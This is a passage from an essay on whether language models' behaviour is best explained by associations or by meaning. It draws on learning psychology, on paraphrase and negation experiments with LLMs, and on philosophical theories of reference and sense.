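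The third kind of meaning is reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for, as "Paris" stands for a city in France.

When a model's answers depend on what the prompt means, explaining why it gave one answer instead of another requires referring to that meaning. When a mistake depends on a wrong internal state, the explanation must also include what that state represents. Otherwise, it would not distinguish a model that misread the subject from one that read it correctly and made an error later.

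Reference does not help predict text. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is not H₂O. Before anyone there knew chemistry, its books could match ours word for word. Two models trained identically on the two sets of books would have the same weights and give the same answers, although "water" would refer to different liquids. Reference matters for other questions, such as whether an answer is true or why an AI agent that buys a ticket gets its user onto a real train.

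### Conditioning people by telling them something

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In *The propositional nature of human associative learning*, Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond (2009) concluded that people learn which events go together by reasoning with propositions, helped by unconscious processes of memory and perception. They rejected the view that experience forms links in the mind automatically.

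Some of the evidence is that a statement can have an effect like that of conditioning. If people are told that a shock will follow a light, they sweat when the light comes on, even before they have felt a shock. Their response drops when the experimenter says there will be no more shocks. Cook and Harris published experiments on this "verbal conditioning" in 1937. A link that only repeated pairings can build or weaken would not change so quickly.

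Blocking provides a subtler argument. Suppose prawns give someone a rash, and prawns with avocado give a rash of the same size. If two harmful foods together would cause a bigger rash than one, the avocado must be harmless. If prawns alone already cause the largest possible rash, the avocado could still be harmful. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts blocking in both cases, because the prawns already predict the rash. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which people showed more blocking when the sizes of effects added up, as the reasoning account predicts.

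One of several associationist replies is that a sentence can create a link. *Associative Learning from Verbal Action-Effect Instructions* describes an experiment in which people read instructions such as "To make the screen blue, I will press the left key". They then used the same keys to sort letters into vowels and consonants, and the screen sometimes turned blue. In earlier work, the blue screen had primed the key named in the instruction, even though people had never followed the instruction. Believing that the left key turns the screen blue gives no reason to press it for a vowel, so the priming looks more like a link than an inference.

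Others accept that learning involves propositional reasoning but deny that this competes with an explanation based on links. *A one-system theory that is not propositional (2009)* argues that propositional reasoning needs some basis, which a system of links could plausibly provide. The two theories would then describe the same learning at different levels.

A third reply is that people learn in two ways. *Learning via instructions about observations* describes a theory by Olsson and Phelps in which repeated pairings form links in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, without requiring awareness. Under this theory, instructions work through the cortex and have a weaker effect on automatic responses such as sweating. It therefore predicts that real shocks add to the effect of a warning.

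*Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?* points out that both theories can accommodate either result, which makes the prediction less decisive than it looks. For example, if real shocks strengthen the response, a propositional theorist can say that experience made people more certain that the warning was true.

Fast responses might help decide between the theories, since they leave little time to reason. *Rapid Top-Down Control of Behavior Due to Propositional Knowledge* describes earlier experiments that found blocking in a rapid test where people had no reason to deliberate. When people learned about the first cue only from a written instruction, their fast responses and their considered ratings no longer agreed. The earlier researchers took this as evidence for links, but the paper concludes, as its title indicates, that propositional knowledge can control fast behaviour too.

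### The same test for language models

The equivalent evidence in a language model would be that one statement in the prompt immediately produces a response and a second statement removes it. For example, a prompt might warn that a tool is faulty and later report that it has been repaired. The control prompt would use nearly the same words but leave the warning in place.

*How LLMs Might Think (2026)* applies to language models the criterion that reasons cannot directly change an associative step. The word "directly" matters because a retraction that worked at once might have outweighed a stored link without changing it.

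Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiment on redefining words comes close to this test, because they also added sentences that supported or undermined the redefinition. With no instruction, the odd sentence "The letter eats crumbs" hardly changed how the model completed "The cat chased the tiny gray". It also made little difference when they told the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse", which fits the sentence. But when they told the model to interpret "mouse" as "letter", the same sentence made it respond much as if they had told it the opposite.

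If each cue added a fixed amount to the response, the odd sentence would have had the same effect every time. An associationist can treat the instruction as an occasion setter, a cue that changes the effect of another, but must then explain why the odd sentence conflicts with one instruction and agrees with the other, even though the two instructions contain the same words. The easiest explanation is that the instructions have different meanings. The evidence comes from 30 words and one model. Simple priming also occurred, since mentioning both words made both somewhat more probable where the redefinition did not apply.

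### The argument for adding meaning

The general argument has three steps:

1. Texts with the same sense have the same effect on a model's answers even if their wording differs, and a change of sense changes the effect.
2. Pairings of words with responses, described without reference to sense, do not predict this.
3. The best explanation of the model's answers therefore mentions sense.

Taken strictly, the first premise is false of both people and models, because wording can change how anyone answers a survey. But the argument only needs changes of sense to affect answers much more than changes of wording do. Its conclusion concerns only the first kind of meaning and does not imply that a model's words refer to anything.

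### Experiments with paraphrases

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions about facts and mathematics. Another model reworded each question, and two automatic checks removed rewordings that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample of the rewordings asked exactly the same thing as the originals. The researchers turned off random token choice, so it could not explain any differences in the answers.

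Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, which seems to support the first premise, but many changes on individual questions cancelled out. On one test of common misconceptions, a small Qwen3 model's answers to the original wording were as accurate overall as its majority answers across the different wordings, yet the two answers received different grades on 23% of the questions. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, received more than one grade on 30% of questions in a test of obscure facts and on 8% in competition mathematics. Larger Qwen3 models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent.

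These figures show that wording matters, but any one rewording has a smaller effect than they suggest. If each rewording had a 3% chance of changing the grade, ten rewordings would change it at least once 26% of the time. A model that only slightly prefers one answer to another can also switch after a very small change in the input. This would explain why the obscure facts, which models often do not know, caused more trouble than the mathematics.

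Scoring is another source of apparent inconsistency. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) reworded the instructions around questions, such as how to label the options, but not the questions. Under a rigid scoring method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on science questions had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the wordings. When another language model judged whether the answers were right, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

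Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely an artefact of scoring. This is convincing for average accuracy but less so for individual answers, because in their check with human judges, only 73% of questions received the same grade under all 12 versions of the instructions.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences (2026)* found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 checked rewordings. This finding concerns overall rates, which can stay the same when individual choices change in opposite directions.

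The rewordings may also differ slightly in meaning. *Apples to Apples? (2026)* argues that paraphrases are often similar in meaning but not identical, and that there is no theoretical reason for a model to give them similar probabilities. This is a good reason not to expect two phrasings of a sentence to have the same probability. It is a weaker reason to accept different answers when both versions ask for the capital of Spain, because small differences in emphasis should not change the answer.

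Evidence from activity inside the models is mixed. *Invariant Atoms (2026)* looked for features that respond to changes of meaning but not to rewording. The features it found still worked on new pairs of texts with very small edits, such as replacing "hunting" with "sleeping" in a request to describe the behaviour of domestic cats. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare (2026)*, rewording sometimes changed internal activity more than a change of meaning did. However, the rewordings also altered more of the text's surface, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of meaning. A model also has to keep track of wording to continue a text in the same style, so a large internal change need not affect how it interprets the text.

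### Questions with "not"

The other half of the first premise is that changing the meaning changes the effect. Yoon, Lim and colleagues tested this in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) by inserting "not" or a similar expression into questions that models had answered correctly. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which almost any city except Madrid would be a good answer.

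The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases on average. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 60% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 48%. Some repetition may be reasonable, since a reader could assume such an odd question contained a typo. But this would not obviously explain why repetition became more common when the model was more confident of its original answer, since someone who is certain that Madrid is the capital should find it easier to avoid giving it as an answer.

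When the models did change their answers, the new answer was of the right kind, such as another city, at least 87% of the time. Yoon and colleagues traced how this happened in four open models. The word "not" weakened the attention that retrieves the original answer, strengthened information about the kind of answer required, and activated units that favour a particular alternative, such as Paris. In one Gemma model, "not" changed the activity at the end of the prompt in a similar way for questions on very different subjects. Removing the average change restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases.

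This mechanism resembles both a rule and an association. The same signal suppresses whichever answer the question excludes, so it is not a stored link between "not" and certain words. But it pushes against the original answer with limited strength, like an inhibitor in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. If "Madrid" starts far enough ahead of "Paris", it stays ahead, as "walk" did in the question about the nearby car wash.

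Research suggests that people process a negation by first thinking of the original meaning and then using it to work out what to exclude. In the models, by contrast, knowledge of the original answer mostly interferes. The first premise therefore holds as a tendency in these models, but with many exceptions, which depend on how strong the familiar answer is, as they do in altered riddles.

### Whether sense is similarity of use

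According to the second premise, pairings alone do not predict the effects of sense. An associationist can object that models learn which words people use in similar ways, and that having the same sense is nothing more than being used in similar ways. Linguists call this general approach distributional semantics. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis (2023)* applies it to language models and holds that their internal vectors contain only what the models can recover from how words occur together, for example that "ball" tends to occur with "kick" or "chase".

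Similar use is already more than association in the ordinary sense. "Doctor" and "nurse" are related in meaning and also associated, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on associationism gives "horse" and "zebra" as a pair related in meaning without a direct association. "Horse" and "zebra" are linked because they occur with many of the same words. An associationist can treat this as generalisation between similar cues.

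Opposites are harder for the associationist to explain, because they also appear in similar contexts. "Opens" and "shuts" both occur with shops, doors and times of day, so a simple measure of similar use would predict that swapping them makes little difference. The associationist could use a finer measure that compares what people write after each sentence. "The shop opens at six" and "The shop shuts at six" are followed by different remarks about when to arrive.

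But most sentences in prompts are new, so nobody has written anything after them. To predict their effect, the theory has to derive a sentence's use from its words and their arrangement. It would then treat "Audrey wronged Max" and "Max wronged Audrey" differently and two good paraphrases alike. This makes it a theory of sense, plus the claim that models learn sense from use. The objection may be right about where a model's grasp of sense comes from, and Rothschild could accept it as an associationist about learning. But it is not a defence of a theory that mentions only pairings of words.

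### Whether sense is only a label

Roitblat makes a different objection. He accepts that contexts are lawfully related to the words a model produces, but calls distributional meaning an intervening variable, a term that only summarises measurements. On this view, saying that two prompts get the same answer because they have the same sense just restates that they get the same answer.

The claim that a prompt's sense determines the model's answer would be just a summary of the answers if researchers used them to decide which prompts have the same sense. In the paraphrase experiments, however, people and automatic checks decided this beforehand. The claim could therefore fail, and sometimes did, so it is more than a summary. Showing that sense corresponds to something inside the model takes further evidence, such as the experiments in which exchanging one internal pattern for another changed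 the model's answers about a country's capital, language and continent together.

Although weighted connections produce every answer a language model gives, a full description of them would still leave something for sense to explain, contrary to what an associationist might argue. A pocket calculator's circuits determine every digit it displays, but it takes arithmetic to explain why calculators with quite different circuits all display 12 after 7 + 5. Similarly, models with different weights can answer "Madrid" to many wordings of one question, and those wordings share a sense.

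When a calculator gives a wrong answer, arithmetic no longer explains the result, and an engineer has to examine the circuits. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues needed the strength of the suppression to explain why models answered "Madrid" when the question excluded it. The best explanation of a model's behaviour therefore includes meaning, but it also needs the strengths of competing responses to predict when the model will fail to follow that meaning. How much each part explains depends on the model and the task.

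### Theories of what gives words meaning

Philosophers would still disagree about whether a model's words mean anything even if it followed the sense of prompts perfectly. Millière and Buckner survey the main positions. The sceptical ones start from a problem that Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a Chinese dictionary alone, because each definition leads only to more Chinese words. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that models trained only on text are in this position, and so cannot learn meaning.

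Bender and Koller's argument is compatible with an associative account of behaviour but does not depend on one. A model that reasoned by strict logical rules would still have learned only from text, so evidence that models do more than associate does not weaken their argument.

Titus argues that the statistical properties of text explain a model's behaviour better than the text's meaning does. Her claim contradicts the conclusion of the argument for adding sense, so experiments with paraphrases and negation bear directly on her claim. Her position is the closest in the survey to an associative account.

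Mandelkern and Linzen hold that a model's words can refer to things in the same way ours often do. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still talk about Feynman. The name refers to him because speakers have passed it along from the people who named him. If a model counts as part of this community of speakers, its use of "Feynman" may refer to Feynman even if it has many false beliefs about him, or none at all.

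Kripke thought that a speaker who picks up a name has to intend to use it for the same person as before, and it is unclear whether models can intend anything. Koch replies that the models' design can take the place of this intention, because developers build them to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp thinks that mechanical repetition is enough for a name to keep its reference. All these philosophers could accept a wholly associative account of the models' behaviour. If repetition can pass on reference, a simple link from "physicist" to "Feynman" could produce a name that refers to Feynman.

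Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Many words, such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", have meaning without referring to a clear object in the world. In the theory they draw on, a concept's role includes the inferences it supports. A model that linked "bachelor" to "unmarried" only as people link salt to pepper would not have the concept of a bachelor, because it could not infer that a married man is not one. If models' behaviour turned out to be purely associative, Piantadosi and Hill would have to give up either their theory or the claim that models mean what they write.

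Their theory has other difficulties. If meaning depends on the whole network of concepts, changing any part of the network could change the meaning of every word. Ned Block, who developed this kind of theory, also required concepts to connect perception with action, and a model that only reads and writes text does not perceive or act in any straightforward sense.

Lederman and Mahowald start by comparing language models to cultural technologies such as libraries, whose contents have meaning because people wrote them. This view fits well with association. But a model can draw a picture from keyboard characters and invent a name for one of its parts. Nobody had used that name for that part before, so the model cannot have inherited the reference from people's writing. They therefore add that a model has beliefs and intentions, including the intention to name something, if the most workable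 explanation of its behaviour attributes them to it.

This addition makes meaning depend partly on which explanation of behaviour works best. If an associative account explained the invented name more simply, there would be no reason to attribute an intention, and Lederman and Mahowald's solution to the problem would no longer work.

Mollo and Millière build on the view that a state's history of selection determines what it represents. Training a model to predict the next token does not seem to select states for carrying information about the world, since the target is only more text. They argue that fine-tuning on human preferences can select for this, for example when people reward true answers.
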